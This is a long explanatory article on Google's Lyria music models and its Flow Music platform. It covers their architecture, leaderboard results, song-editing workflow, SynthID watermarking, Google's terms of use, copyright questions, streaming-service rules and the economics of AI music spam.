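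A second component, MusicCoCa, gives the model the style to play by converting a recording or a written description into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. The Lyria Team trained MusicCoCa on captioned music so that a recording and its description get similar embeddings. During the main training, each example came with the embedding of its own audio, so the recordings did not need captions. When someone uses the finished model, the embedding of their prompt replaces the audio embedding.

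Embeddings can also be added. The sum of the embeddings for "techno" and "flute" is close to the embedding for "techno flute". A user can also give one prompt more weight than another. The Lyria Team shifted these weights over 60 seconds to move the music from one style to another, and did this for 128 pairs of prompts. Riffusion's interpolation had a similar effect, but it joined separate clips.

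Text is an imperfect substitute for audio. In early experiments with Lyria RealTime, a sister model that Google offers only through its API, a small network could distinguish text embeddings from audio embeddings more than 90% of the time, and music made from text sounded worse. The team trained another network to shift each text embedding towards the embeddings of high-quality recordings.

The main part of Magenta RealTime is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, with about 750 million adjustable values. It generates two seconds of music, or 800 tokens, at a time, based on the style and the previous ten seconds. To reduce computation, it receives only the first four tokens of each past frame, so its input is 1,000 tokens of history plus 12 for the style. SpectroStream's decoder then turns the new tokens into sound. On an Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip, the model produces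 1.8 seconds of music per second, so it finishes a two-second chunk in about 1.1 seconds, fast enough for the music to play without gaps.

Parts of this design come from MusicLM, a research model that Google introduced in 2023. MusicLM also predicted audio tokens and used a shared embedding for text and sound, but it ran several language models in sequence, which was too slow for live use. Magenta RealTime replaced them with a single model and added the two-second chunks.

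Lyria RealTime has the same general architecture but more controls. Before generating the audio for a chunk, it predicts tokens for properties such as tempo, brightness and the balance of instruments. A user's settings make some of those tokens more likely, and the audio then follows the predicted tokens. A small network fills in the other 48 tokens per frame, which slightly improves the sound and brings the total to 1,600 tokens a second.

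*DEMON* (2026), a paper on real-time music generation with diffusion, points out that because the model works in chunks, a new instruction takes effect only when the next chunk starts, and the model cannot revise music it has already produced. The ten-second memory limits songwriting more. It is long enough for a melody or a chord progression, but the Lyria Team acknowledges that the models cannot create longer song structures on their own.

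Five music enthusiasts ran into related problems when they each tried Lyria RealTime for 20 minutes in MusicFX DJ, an application that DeepMind had built with Google Labs staff, including Roman. They enjoyed reacting to a stream that kept changing, and one compared it to improvising with other musicians. But they could steer the music only broadly. Another participant said that a melody he liked would sometimes drop out and he couldn't bring it back.

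### Which design does Lyria 3 use?

A group of independent musicians sued Google over Lyria 3, alleging among other things that the company had extracted "voiceprints" of their singing. Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists’ Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit* reports that Google replied in court in June 2026 that Magenta RealTime, which shares Lyria's architecture, "contains no trace of voiceprints". The outlet paraphrased Google's remark about the architecture, so Google's own wording may have been narrower.

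Taken literally, it contradicts the model card, because predicting tokens in order is a different method from latent diffusion. The card is the better guide because it deals specifically with Lyria 3 and is meant to describe the model to developers. Its description also fits what Lyria 3 Pro can do, since a model that only had access to the last ten seconds could hardly bring back a chorus after a minute-long verse and bridge.

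"Lyria" in the filing most likely refers to the whole family or to Lyria RealTime, which does share Magenta RealTime's design. Lyria 3 may still have borrowed components from that design, such as the shared embedding for text and audio. But nobody outside Google can confirm that, and inspecting Magenta RealTime would show little about how Lyria 3 generates a song.

Lyria 3.5 is probably a diffusion model as well. The model card covers "Lyria 3 and subsequent versions", but Google DeepMind last updated it in March, four months before Lyria 3.5 came out.

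### How good does it sound?

Google published no benchmark scores with Lyria 3.5. In July it promised more natural melodies, more expressive singing and better pronunciation, and its September post gives no scores either. According to the model card, people and software evaluated Lyria 3 on musical quality, vocals, audio clarity and how well the result followed the prompt. The card reports gains over Lyria 2 in clarity and prompt following, without figures, and gives no results for musical quality or vocals.

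Some qualities of a song are hard to measure. A song can follow every instruction and still bore people, so outside listening tests are useful. Lyria's developers discussed the importance of "vibe" in human evaluations on an episode of Google's podcast *Release Notes*, according to the episode notes.

The best test of songs with vocals is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*. Like the company's instrumental leaderboard, it relies on blind votes between two tracks made from the same prompt. Each model must write its own lyrics. Artificial Analysis adjusts the tracks to similar loudness, because listeners tend to favour the louder one, and accepts a vote only after the evaluator has heard at least ten seconds of each.

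In November 2026, Lyria 3.5 was fifth of 13 models with a score of 1051, and Lyria 3 Pro was sixth with 1048. Both scores have a margin of 18 points either way. Suno v6 led with 1144. On the usual version of this scale, a lead of d points corresponds to the following share of wins:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Suno's 93-point lead means that evaluators would choose it over Lyria 3.5 about 63% of the time. Suno is still comfortably ahead in the vote, although Music Business Worldwide headlined its report on Lyria 3.5's release *Watch out, Suno*. The three-point difference between Lyria 3.5 and Lyria 3 Pro is far too small to show any improvement.

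An older Artificial Analysis leaderboard scored instrumental music by public vote. In September, Lyria 3 Pro had 1102 points and Lyria 3.5 had 1085, so the newer model was, if anything, slightly behind. The startup's highest-scoring model, FUZZ-2.0 Raw, had 1034 points, which means listeners would prefer Lyria 3 Pro to it about 60% of the time, so moving to Google's model improved the platform's instrumental music. Scores from the two leaderboards are not comparable because each has its own voters and reference point.

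Neither result rules out the improvements Google claimed. Someone who votes after ten seconds may never hear the second verse, and most prompts in the test do not specify an exact length or tempo. But better pronunciation should have won Lyria 3.5 more votes, and any such effect was too small to detect, even with more than 3,000 comparisons.

Adorni, Papandrea and colleagues (2026), in *TTM-Bench*, tested something different: how closely the music matched a description. They started from 100 commercial recordings, extracted features such as genre, tempo and timbre, and had a language model turn these into prompts. Each of 13 systems then made 2,000 clips of 30 seconds. Software removed any vocals and compared the clips with the prompts and the original recordings. The overall score combined three measures, each from 0 to 1:

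score = 0.40 × match with the prompt + 0.35 × match in genre + 0.25 × match in tempo and timbre

Lyria 3 scored 0.460, 0.665 and 0.868 on these measures, for an overall score of 0.634. Lyria 2 scored 0.585 overall, and about two-thirds of the improvement came from a closer match with the prompt. This supports Google DeepMind's claim that Lyria 3 follows instructions better. Lyria 3 was level with Stable Audio 2.5 and Stable Audio 3, two models from Stability AI, and ahead of all nine open models. It took 11.6 seconds on average to return a clip, about a third of the 36.4 seconds Lyria 2 took.

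The test had no human listeners, so a high score does not mean the music was enjoyable. The method is also partly circular, because Adorni and colleagues used the same program, CLAP, to select the prompts that best matched the original recordings and later to score how well the new clips matched the prompts. Any systematic errors in CLAP would affect both stages. The test did not include Lyria 3.5 or singing.

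### Limits and filters

Developers using Lyria 3.5 through the API can't edit a clip over several prompts, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user*. Each request generates a new clip, and even the same prompt can give a different result. Someone who likes everything except the drums has to describe the song again and may lose the melody. But Flow Music lets users edit through its agent, so its tools must rely on the application or on functions of the model that Google does not offer to developers.

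Google also filters each prompt and blocks requests for a specific artist's voice or for copyrighted lyrics. A prompt that names an artist may still be allowed. In the Gemini app, Lyria uses the name as "broad creative inspiration", as Yawili and Hamed Torres put it, and makes something in a similar style or mood. A song can therefore come close to imitating a singer's voice even if nobody asked for an imitation.

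Another filter compares the finished music with existing content. Google has not disclosed how similar a song must be before the filter stops it, or how often it misses a copy. Yawili and Hamed Torres concede that the approach "might not be foolproof" and invite rights holders to report problems. A songwriter who pastes in the words of their own released song could also have the request wrongly blocked, because the text matches copyrighted lyrics no matter who submits it.

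## How a user makes a song on the platform

A user of Google Flow Music chats with an agent called the Producer, which runs on Gemini. Users can also speak their requests, according to the technology site Geeky Gadgets. Gemini interprets each request and passes instructions to a specialised model or an editing function. At the time of the sale, the specialised models were Lyria 3 for music, Nano Banana for cover art and Veo for video.

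Google has since moved to Lyria 3.5, but it is less clear which model Flow Music uses for video. In May, 9to5Google's *Google Flow AI video editing & music tools getting dedicated apps* (2026) reported that Flow Music would use Gemini Omni, a newer model, to make music videos. Two months later, Music Business Worldwide's *Google’s Flow Music adds song generation, editing and stem splitting to Spaces* still listed Veo alongside Gemini and Nano Banana. Google's App Store page for Flow Music also lists Veo, so Google may have added Omni without replacing Veo.

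Several models share the work, so a song can disappoint because Gemini misread the request or because Lyria performed it badly. Gizmodo's *Help! I Generated a Song With Google's New Music Model* describes both problems. The Producer first asked what the reviewer had been listening to. The reviewer answered with a long description of the band Black Midi, without naming it, and expected a drum track at most. The Producer treated the whole answer as a prompt and returned a complete song that sounded almost nothing like the band. Lyria 3.5 also sang "cathedral" as "Cathy-drull".

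### One song from start to finish

Suppose a user wants a relaxed song for a rainy evening. The user, the song and its timings are invented, but each step relies on a documented feature. The opening request, "make a lofi beat", comes from Roman's announcement. Most of the editing details come from *Edit a song* (2026), a programmers' guide by an outside company whose service lets other software operate Flow Music accounts. The Producer probably uses the same functions, though Google may have changed them since the guide came out in June.

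The first request names only a genre, lo-fi, which is a mellow and slightly muffled style related to hip-hop. It leaves the tempo, instruments and length open, so the agent presumably writes a fuller description for Lyria. Each request returns up to two clips for comparison, according to *FlowMusic API v1* (2026), by the same company. The user picks one with piano, bass and drums at 80 beats per minute. Such a short request can easily produce generic music. TuneCore, a music distributor that offers Flow Music to its artists, suggests adding a detail, as in "Lofi beat with a melancholic cello".

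Next, the user pastes in a verse and a chorus, or asks the agent to write them. A re-singing function takes the new lyrics, with each part labelled, and by default reuses the sound description from the original clip. It is unclear how much of the original recording the function keeps, so the user should check the piano as well as the voice. A line with too many syllables may sound rushed, and Lyria can still mispronounce words.

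The user likes the verse but finds the second chorus flat, and asks for a bigger one with strings. The replacement function needs an instruction and a start and end time in seconds, so the agent first has to locate the chorus. Flow Music records when lyrics start and end in sung clips, which may help. At 80 beats per minute, a four-beat bar lasts 3 seconds, so an eight-bar chorus that starts at 1:12 runs from 72 to 96 seconds. Each beat lasts 0.75 seconds, so if the new section starts half a second late, the join falls between two beats. Lyria also has to match the key, tempo and voice of the music on either side.

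A related function extends a song by up to 300 seconds, from the end or from an earlier point. For example, the user could ask for a long instrumental ending without changing the verses.

Changing an instrument can mean processing the existing recording or generating a new one. Google's App Store page offers "make the bass punchier" as a sample request. One way to do this is with an equaliser, which makes chosen frequencies louder or quieter. Flow Music's equaliser adjusts bass, middle and treble by up to 12 decibels (dB) in either direction. Decibels convert to a change in the height of the sound wave as follows:

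ratio = 10^(dB / 20)

Boosting the low frequencies by 6 dB with the equaliser roughly doubles their amplitude. But the equaliser works on the whole mix, so the kick drum gets louder along with the bass guitar. The other built-in effects control volume, reverb, left-right position, fades and trimming.

None of these effects can turn a piano into a guitar. Lyria has to generate new audio to do that, for example through the cover function, which restyles the entire song and has a strength setting from 0 to 1. 9to5Google reported in May that restyling can keep the original melody and structure.

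Tempo is harder to change because none of the six kinds of edit in the programmers' guide alters it alone. The closest example is re-singing a song with a new description, "dreamy synthwave, 100 bpm". If a three-minute song went from 80 to 100 beats per minute and kept every bar, it would last 2 minutes 24 seconds, and the second chorus would start at about 0:58 instead of 1:12. The new version might not keep the repaired chorus, so it makes sense to settle the tempo before replacing sections.

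The user then asks for stems. The software takes 15 to 60 seconds to split the song into drums, bass, vocals and "other", which here holds the piano and strings. Lyria delivers a finished stereo mix, so the software has to estimate which sounds belong to which part, and a faint trace of the drums may remain in the vocals.

Finally, the user exports the song. RGB.ir's *Google Flow Music, formerly Riffusion*, a product profile based on Google's help pages, lists MP3, WAV and M4A downloads. MP3 and M4A files are usually smaller because they discard some detail, so WAV is better for further studio work. Users can also download several songs as a zip file.

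Keeping copies is sensible, given what happened during the sale. giacomo.mov reported in *Google Just Acquired ProducerAI* that ProducerAI emailed users in February, advising them to download all their songs. The service was to switch models on 20 February, making past content inaccessible. The article, published on an AI video company's blog, does not reproduce the email, but it suggests that ProducerAI gave a warning before at least some of the library losses users later complained about.

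An edit can fail because Google's filters block the instruction and return no audio, or because the account already has too many Flow Music requests running. It is unclear how far users can edit recordings they upload. In May, Roman described taking a famous song, keeping its melody and structure, and changing its style and lyrics, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Flow adds agentic brainstorming, more precise editing tools and sharing features* (2026). But in June the outside company's service could not edit uploads, apparently because they had not been made in a Flow Music conversation, though Google's own app may have allowed more.

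### Editing compared with prompting again

Google and the founders contrast this process with typing a prompt and hoping for a good result. According to giacomo.mov, Roman said that ProducerAI was not a tool where people "roll the slot machine, and something will come out". Forsgren called Flow Music a space for "exploration and iteration".

Editing has a real advantage when it leaves the good parts of a song alone. Suppose a song has four sections and a user likes one attempt in five at any section. If the user has to generate the whole song each time, the chance of liking all four sections at once is:

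(1/5)⁴ = 1/625

Suppose a song has four sections, each with an independent one-in-five chance of being good. Generating the whole song at once would take 625 attempts on average to get four good sections. If the user can keep each good section and retry only the others, the average is five attempts per section, or 20 in total. Real sections are not independent, since Lyria tends to give a song one style throughout, but retrying them separately can still take far fewer attempts.

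The result for each section still depends partly on chance, so a user may generate it several times. When Google introduced the replace and extend tools in April, one of its sample prompts was to try five variations of a guitar solo "to find the perfect take", as 9to5Google's *Google renames brand-new ProducerAI music editor to ‘Google Flow Music’* reported. The user can discard a bad solo without losing the rest of the song.

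A recorded demonstration gives some support to Google's claim. In *How Google's New AI Turns Anyone Into a Music Producer* (2026), an April episode of The Neuron's podcast, the host, Corey, and Kendall Rankin, the former ProducerAI executive now at Google, asked for a garage rock song about AI. The first version got the background vocals wrong, according to The Neuron's accompanying newsletter, *This AI just made our podcast theme song*. Corey asked for "more fuzz" (a more distorted guitar), and the second version worked. The agent also asked for creative direction for a music video, which Veo took about ten minutes to make.

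The host got a better song in two attempts, but the conversation may not have been the reason. A second song from the original prompt might also have fixed the vocals. The host also had a member of the product team with them, which most users do not. A fair test would have listeners blindly compare songs made through step-by-step edits with songs made from a single detailed prompt, with the same number of attempts for each.

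Musicians who tried Flow Music after the renaming described less successful sessions in online comments. One asked for a solo banjo with no other instruments, but drums, a fiddle and a guitar came in after ten seconds. Another wanted a keyboard and a guitar to trade phrases in a progressive metal piece. When this musician asked for a better keyboard tone, the keyboard disappeared, and further prompts did not bring it back. When they asked for quieter drums, the music slowed down.

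These complaints are anonymous, and people with a failed song have more reason to post than people with a decent one. But the problems are consistent with how the tools work. The volume effect applies to a whole clip, so making only the drums quieter requires separate stems. Without them, the agent has to generate new music, which may change the other instruments too. Some commenters thought a chat was the wrong way to work on finished recordings and wanted an editor that kept the parts separate from the start.

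Better editing also doesn't help much if a user dislikes every version. MusicRadar wrote that ProducerAI's songs, much like those of Suno and Udio, imitated a genre convincingly but lacked "soul, flair and humanity", though its tech editor noted the more conversational interface. Gizmodo's reviewer liked the failed Black Midi song for its strangeness but never tried the options for refining it, so the review covers only the first attempt. Google DeepMind advises people to "carefully check" that Lyria's tracks fit their vision.

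The evidence for Google's claim is strongest when a user replaces one section of a song and keeps the rest. It is much weaker for changing a single instrument throughout a song, which human producers routinely do.

### Building instruments with Spaces

Spaces lets users build their own instruments, effects and small music apps. The user describes the tool in plain language, the agent writes the code, and the result runs in the browser. The user can then try it and ask for changes. Google calls this "vibe coding", a common term for having a language model write software from a description.

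An instrument made of ordinary code gives musicians a kind of control that a song generator cannot, because they decide what to play once the instrument works. Pressing the same key always plays the same note, unless the instrument's design includes some randomness, whereas Lyria produces different recordings from the same prompt.

An echo effect is a simple example. TuneCore's guide suggests asking the Producer to add a quarter-note delay, an echo one beat later, to a synthesiser melody. The built-in effects in the programmers' guide do not include an echo, but a user could build one as a Space. At 80 beats per minute the echo should arrive after 0.75 seconds, which is 33,075 samples at 44,100 samples a second. The core of a basic version fits in one line:

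y(n) = x(n) + 0.5 · y(n − 33,075)

Here x(n) is the incoming sound at sample n, and y(n) is what the listener hears. The factor of 0.5 halves the amplitude on each pass, so the echoes have 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on of the original amplitude. If the agent wrote 1.1 instead, each echo would be louder than the last until the sound distorted. A user could hear that fault without reading the code, but would have to describe it well enough for the agent to correct it.

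Google's examples range from a small piano-style keyboard, which people play with their computer's keys, to a modular patching environment called Node Atlas. In a modular system, each box on the screen, or node, does one job, such as generating a tone or filtering a sound, and the user connects the nodes with virtual cables. A tone generator connected to a filter and then to an echo makes a basic synthesiser.

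Cables can also carry control signals. For example, a wave that rises and falls twice a second could open and close the filter, making the sound pulse. Musicians call this modulation. According to MusicRadar, Node Atlas includes modulation, synthesis, sample playback and a wide range of effects.

MusicRadar's tech editor built two tools in Spaces in about ten minutes. They were a granular synthesiser, which makes new sounds from tiny fragments of audio, and a drum machine in the style of the Roland TR-909, with a sequencer that used probability to decide which drum hits to play. The editor found Spaces "a little glitchy and unpredictable" but fun, and more interesting than the song generator. This short trial showed that the idea works, but not whether the tools would be reliable on stage.

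Users can share their Spaces, and others can remix them. For example, someone who finds a good keyboard but wants an echo can start from the existing tool and ask for an echo to be added. According to TuneCore, users can remix any creation that its maker has set to public.

On 24 July 2026, Google brought the platform's song tools into Spaces. Music Business Worldwide reported that users can generate songs there, make covers, extend tracks, replace sections, split stems, and create lyrics, images and videos. A user could, for example, ask for an app with a button that makes five versions of a chorus and plays them in turn. Suno already had an editing workstation called Suno Studio, and Udio had one called Sessions. Spaces lets users design their own workstation, but they also have to deal with any faults in its code.

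Google then let users run these tools in ordinary studio software. Most producers record, arrange and mix in a digital audio workstation (DAW) and add instruments and effects to it as plugins. In October, Synthtopia's *Google Wants You To Vibe Code Audio Plugins* (2026) quoted Google's announcement that users can export Spaces as VST3 and AU plugins. Many DAWs accept VST3, a format from the music software company Steinberg, and AU is Apple's format. Pro Tools, a common DAW in professional studios, has traditionally required a third format, AAX, so its users may need a converter.

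A plugin must also process sound in real time. A DAW typically requests sound in short blocks. At 44,100 samples a second, a block of 256 samples lasts about 5.8 milliseconds, and if the plugin takes longer than that, the listener may hear a click or a gap. A tool that runs well alone in a browser could struggle in a project with 30 other tracks. Synthtopia reported the announcement but did not test any exported plugins. A plugin that generates songs would also need an internet connection to reach Lyria.

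### A new name, mobile apps and artists' projects

In April 2026, Google added editing tools to ProducerAI that let users replace or extend part of a track, or replace several choruses at once. At the same time, it gave the platform a new name that linked it to Flow, the company's video studio.

Google introduced the next changes on 19 May at I/O, its annual developer conference. Flow Music gained a beta iPhone app, with an Android version to follow, and the website stayed in use. Users could now translate the lyrics, rework the beat or change the style in one part of a song without altering the rest. According to SiliconANGLE, Roman said creators often had to move between expensive single-purpose applications, which interrupted their work.

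Google also announced a Flow Agent and Flow Tools at the conference, but both belong to the video studio. The agent helps users plan a project, and Flow Tools lets them build and share their own editing tools. Flow Music already had the Producer and Spaces for similar purposes.

The App Store page listed an average rating of 4.3 out of 5 from only 32 ratings. Google promises there that Flow Music "learns your aesthetic" as a person uses it, but doesn't explain how. Riffusion had made a similar promise about FUZZ. The store rates the app for ages 13 and up, but RGB.ir found a minimum age of 18 in Google's help pages.

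Google moved the platform to Lyria 3.5 five days after the July upgrade to Spaces, and plugin export followed in October.

On 19 November, *See some of the work from Google Flow and Flow Music Sessions* (Doyle, 2026) presented projects from Google's latest artist residencies. They include visual works and custom audio tools, so at least some of the artists used Google's AI to build tools for playing or processing sound, as well as to generate finished pieces. The showcase mainly gives ordinary users ideas. Artists from the distributor Believe may have more influence on the product, because Google arranged for a group of them to meet its developers every week.

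## What happens to a finished song: watermark, ownership and release

An exported song is an ordinary audio file with a hidden watermark that identifies it as made by Google's AI. Google's terms set out what the user may do with the song, and copyright law determines whether the user can stop other people from copying it. Streaming services have their own rules on AI music.

### How SynthID marks a song

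Everything ProducerAI generates carries SynthID, Google's inaudible watermark, as Roman announced at the time of the sale. Because SynthID is part of the sound itself, it is harder to lose than the title or artist name stored with an audio file, which anyone can edit.

Google DeepMind's *SynthID* describes how software watermarks music. The software converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, the kind of picture Riffusion v1 generated, adds the watermark to it, and converts it back into a sound wave without making the mark audible. Google DeepMind has not explained exactly how it hides the mark. One common technique is to place small changes next to louder sounds of similar pitch, which cover them up.

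A mark too quiet to hear can still be detectable because a detector can combine evidence from a long stretch of sound. A much simpler watermark than SynthID illustrates this. Suppose the software has a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each point in the spectrogram, and makes each point very slightly louder or quieter to match. The detector multiplies each point by its value in the pattern and adds up the results. The music has nothing to do with the pattern, so its contributions mostly cancel out, while the contributions of the mark add up:

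strength of evidence = (s / m) × √N

Here s is the size of each change, m is the typical variation in the music, and N is the number of points. If each change is 1% of the typical variation, 10,000 points give a result of 1, which could easily be chance, while a million points give 10, which is very unlikely to be chance. A spectrogram as detailed as Riffusion's has 51,200 points per second, so a million points cover about 20 seconds of music.

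SynthID can also scan different parts of a track for the mark, which helps show whether only some of it came from Lyria. Users can check a file by uploading it to the Gemini app, according to *Gemini’s Music Generator*.

### What a SynthID result means

A detector can report a mark in a song that has none (a false positive) or miss a mark that is there (a false negative). Requiring stronger evidence before reporting a mark reduces false positives but causes more false negatives.

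The reliability of a positive result also depends on how common marked songs are. A hypothetical detector might find 95% of Lyria songs and wrongly flag 1% of all others. In a batch of 10,000 songs with 100 from Lyria, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 99, so more than half of its positive results would be wrong. If half the batch came from Lyria, only about 1% of its positive results would be wrong. These rates are invented because Google DeepMind's descriptions of SynthID include no error rates for audio. The real false positive rate may be far lower.

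A negative result is weak evidence that a person made the song. Models from Suno and other companies don't add Google's mark. FUZZ presumably didn't either, so songs from the platform's early years probably lack it. A person could also sing lyrics that Gemini wrote, and the recording would contain no AI-generated sound to mark. Sound from an instrument built in Spaces and exported as a plugin probably isn't marked either, because ordinary code produces it on the musician's own computer.

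A positive result also doesn't mean that AI made the whole song. A band might have written and recorded everything except a drum part from Lyria.

Changes to the file can keep a detector from finding the watermark. Google DeepMind says in *Transforming the future of music creation* (2023) that it designed the watermark to survive added noise, MP3 compression, and changes in speed, but it gives no figures for how often the watermark survives.

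Google DeepMind calls SynthID "not a silver bullet", and tests of other audio watermarks also give reason for caution. In *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025), Wen and colleagues tested nine published watermarks against 22 types of alteration in 109 settings, and none survived every alteration. They used watermarks with publicly available code, so the results do not give a failure rate for SynthID, but they make it unlikely that any current audio watermark can survive every alteration.

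### What Google's terms allow

Google lists its general terms of service as the terms of use for Flow Music on the App Store. In the version that took effect on 30 July, Google (2026) promises not to claim ownership of original content that its services generate. Forsgren made the same promise for Flow Music in May. When Google introduced the wording in 2024, it gave the example of a poem written by Gemini, which a user could publish in a book without a licence from Google, according to 9to5Google's *Google updates Terms of Service for 2024* (2024).

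It is less clear whether free users can use their songs commercially. Google lists "Commercial use rights" as a benefit of Flow Music's Starter plan, which comes with a Google AI Plus subscription, and its Plus plan, which comes with Google AI Pro. This suggests that free users do not have those rights, but the general terms neither forbid commercial use of free songs nor treat free and paid songs differently. RGB.ir checked Flow Music's own plans page in August and found nothing about commercial rights.

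Riffusion's rules were stricter. *Riffusion (Google Flow Music) review* (Amjid, 2026) quotes old terms that limited free users to non-commercial purposes and banned reselling unmodified output, for example as a sample pack. Amjid could not confirm whether Google had kept these limits. Google's general terms give precedence to any additional terms for a particular service, so a rule specific to Flow Music would override them.

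Anyone who plans to sell a song is therefore safer making it on a paid plan. It is unclear whether upgrading later covers songs made on the free plan.

Even paying users may not mislead people into thinking that a person created AI-generated content, so inventing a singer with a false life story to promote a song could break the terms. They also may not use songs from the platform to develop machine learning models.

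Google's terms include no warranty of non-infringement, so a song is not guaranteed to be free of other people's material. The terms also limit Google's total liability to the greater of $200 or the fees paid in the previous 12 months. The Starter plan costs $72 a year at the yearly rate, so the limit for a subscriber on that plan would be $200.

### Recordings that users upload

Users keep their rights in recordings they upload, but they must have permission to upload them. For instance, a singer can't assume they're allowed to upload a producer's backing track.

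A user who uploads a recording gives Google a worldwide, royalty-free licence to copy and modify it. The licence is non-exclusive, so the user can still license the recording to others. It lasts as long as intellectual property rights protect the recording. Google may use the recording only for certain purposes, including improving its services and developing new ones. Google may also perform or display the recording publicly if the user has made it visible to others.

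These purposes are broad and could include training a future music model, though the general terms do not mention training on users' songs. Sonilo (2026), which sells a rival tool for making soundtracks, reports that Google's privacy notice allows Google to use uploads and conversations to improve its services, and that users can change this in a setting. Sonilo advises against uploading a client's confidential material without approval, and the same caution would make sense for a band with an unreleased album.

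### How much of a song copyright protects

Google's promise not to claim a song does not give the user a copyright in it. Only the law can give the user the right to stop others from copying the song. Dynamoi's *Do I Own AI Music?*, a guide from a company that sells services to musicians, points out that a platform's ownership terms are separate from copyright protection.

Copyright requires a human author. In the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users of current AI systems enough control over the result to make them its authors. Writing a longer prompt or trying again many times does not change this. But a person's own work remains protected if it is still perceptible in the result, and people can gain protection for creatively arranging or modifying AI-generated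 material. The Office decides case by case how much of a work qualifies.

A user who types "make a lofi beat" and exports the first clip probably has no US copyright in the composition or the recording, because Lyria determined the notes, rhythm and sounds. The user may still publish the track and, on a paid plan, sell it. But the user probably could not use copyright to stop someone else from releasing a copy under another name. The user could also have trouble registering the track with Content ID, YouTube's system for matching uploads against reference recordings, because YouTube requires exclusive rights to the reference material.

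EdiTed Music, a small seller of AI-generated tracks, some made with Lyria and Flow Music, wrote its licence with this problem in mind. The company tells buyers that they are getting its contractual permission to use a track, not a licence of any underlying copyright. Such a contract binds the buyer, but generally not a stranger who copies the track from the buyer's video.

In the second case, a user writes the lyrics, sings them to their own melody and records the vocal over a backing track from Lyria. The user should have copyright in the lyrics, the melody and the recorded performance. The backing track remains unprotected, at least as Lyria generated it. Copying the full song would infringe the user's rights, but copying only an instrumental introduction probably would not.

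If Lyria sings the same lyrics in a generated voice, the user loses the claim to the vocal performance but keeps the claim to the lyrics. The claim to the melody would then depend on who composed it. A musician who wants the stronger claim can download the backing track, record the vocal in other software, and keep the original vocal file as evidence of their contribution.

Many songs made on Flow Music will combine generated material with human choices, because the platform encourages users to replace sections and try variations. Asking for five guitar solos and picking one is unlikely to make the user the author of that solo. Arranging many generated sections into a song might give the user copyright in the arrangement. In early 2025, the Copyright Office registered an image called *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, whose maker, Kent Keirsey, had repeatedly selected and replaced parts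 of an AI-generated picture. The registration covers how Keirsey selected and arranged the parts, but not the parts themselves. Someone who builds a song through similar choices could reasonably argue for the same limited protection, though music may raise different questions.

These are US rules, and other countries may treat the same song differently.

### Getting a song onto streaming services

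Musicians usually get their songs onto streaming services through a distributor, a company that delivers them and collects the royalties. The distributor can reject a song before any streaming service receives it.

TuneCore, owned by Believe, only distributes AI music made with models trained on "fully licensed datasets". The rule applies if a musician used generative AI at any stage, so a single drum loop from an unapproved generator could disqualify a song otherwise recorded by a live band. TuneCore lists Flow Music as an approved partner and gives its artists bonus credits for it. Google's description of the training data is broader than "fully licensed", and its right to use some of that data is disputed in a lawsuit.

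TuneCore's approval is useful to a musician, but it is not independent evidence about the training data, because the two companies are business partners. TuneCore does not explain how it would find out which generator made a drum loop.

The Paris-based streaming service Deezer has published unusually detailed figures on AI music. It began using its own AI detector in early 2025 and began labelling albums that contain AI-generated tracks in June 2025. The detector picks up traces that music generators leave in the sound, so it does not need a watermark, but it has to learn each generator's traces. Deezer named Suno and Udio among the models it could recognise, but it has not published a detection rate for Lyria.

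Deezer keeps the tracks it identifies as AI-generated out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, according to We Rave You's *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated* (2026). People can still search for and play them.

Spotify also accepts AI music. In September 2025 it announced a filter for spam uploads, stricter rules against imitating an artist's voice without permission, and support for an industry standard for disclosing in song credits how an artist used AI. The standard relies on artists and distributors to provide that information. Spotify also said it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in the previous year, though not all of them were necessarily AI music.

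Since 2024, YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic content, and it labels those videos. In July 2025 it clarified that mass-produced, repetitive videos cannot earn money through its partner programme. A channel that posts hundreds of nearly identical videos with Flow Music soundtracks could be ineligible, but using such a soundtrack does not automatically make a video ineligible.

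Apple Music has introduced a "Made with AI" label, according to *Fabryka muzycznego spamu* ("The Music Spam Factory"), a 2026 article in the Polish technology magazine iMagazine.

### Many uploads, few listeners

On 20 April 2026, Deezer announced that more than 44% of the tracks it received each day were AI-generated, or about 75,000 a day and more than two million a month. In January the figures had been 39% and 60,000 a day, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. In April 2025, Deezer had estimated 18%, or about 20,000 a day, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

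Listening is much lower. AI-generated tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company classes about 85% of those streams as fraudulent, usually meaning that software played the tracks to collect royalties. That leaves about 15% as genuine:

1% × 0.15 = 0.15% and 3% × 0.15 = 0.45%

Genuine plays of AI music therefore make up between one in 670 and one in 220 streams on Deezer. We Rave You applied the 85% fraud figure to tracks, but Deezer's statement, as quoted by NE Herald, applies it to streams. The difference matters because a few tracks can account for most of the fake plays while thousands of others have hardly any plays at all.

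Deezer says its own restrictions keep consumption of AI music down, so the low share does not measure how much people would choose if Deezer recommended it. The figures also cover only the music on Deezer that its detector recognised.

### Does easy generation fuel spam?

Streaming fraud takes money from musicians because many services pay royalties from a shared pool. In the simplest version, each stream earns:

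payment per stream = royalty pool / total streams

Suppose the pool is $400,000 for 100 million genuine streams, or 0.4 cents each. An artist with one million streams receives $4,000. If a fraudster adds five million fake streams, the payment per stream drops to about 0.381 cents, so the artist receives about $3,810 and the fraudster about $19,000.

Five million plays of one unknown song would look suspicious, but spread over 5,000 songs, they come to only 1,000 plays each. Recording that many songs used to take a great deal of work. Flow Music's Starter plan now costs $6 a month at the yearly rate and provides enough credits for about 600 songs, or about one cent each. The law firm Venable (2026) argues that the main danger is how abundance changes the incentives for fraud, "not abundance by itself".

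iMagazine made this argument against Google directly in September, when Lyria 3.5 reached the Gemini app and the API. It called the model a machine for producing jingles and background music and said that Google was giving spammers an industrial tool. It also pointed out that Google might have to spend millions filtering the results out of its own service, YouTube Music. The magazine dismissed SynthID as an alibi.

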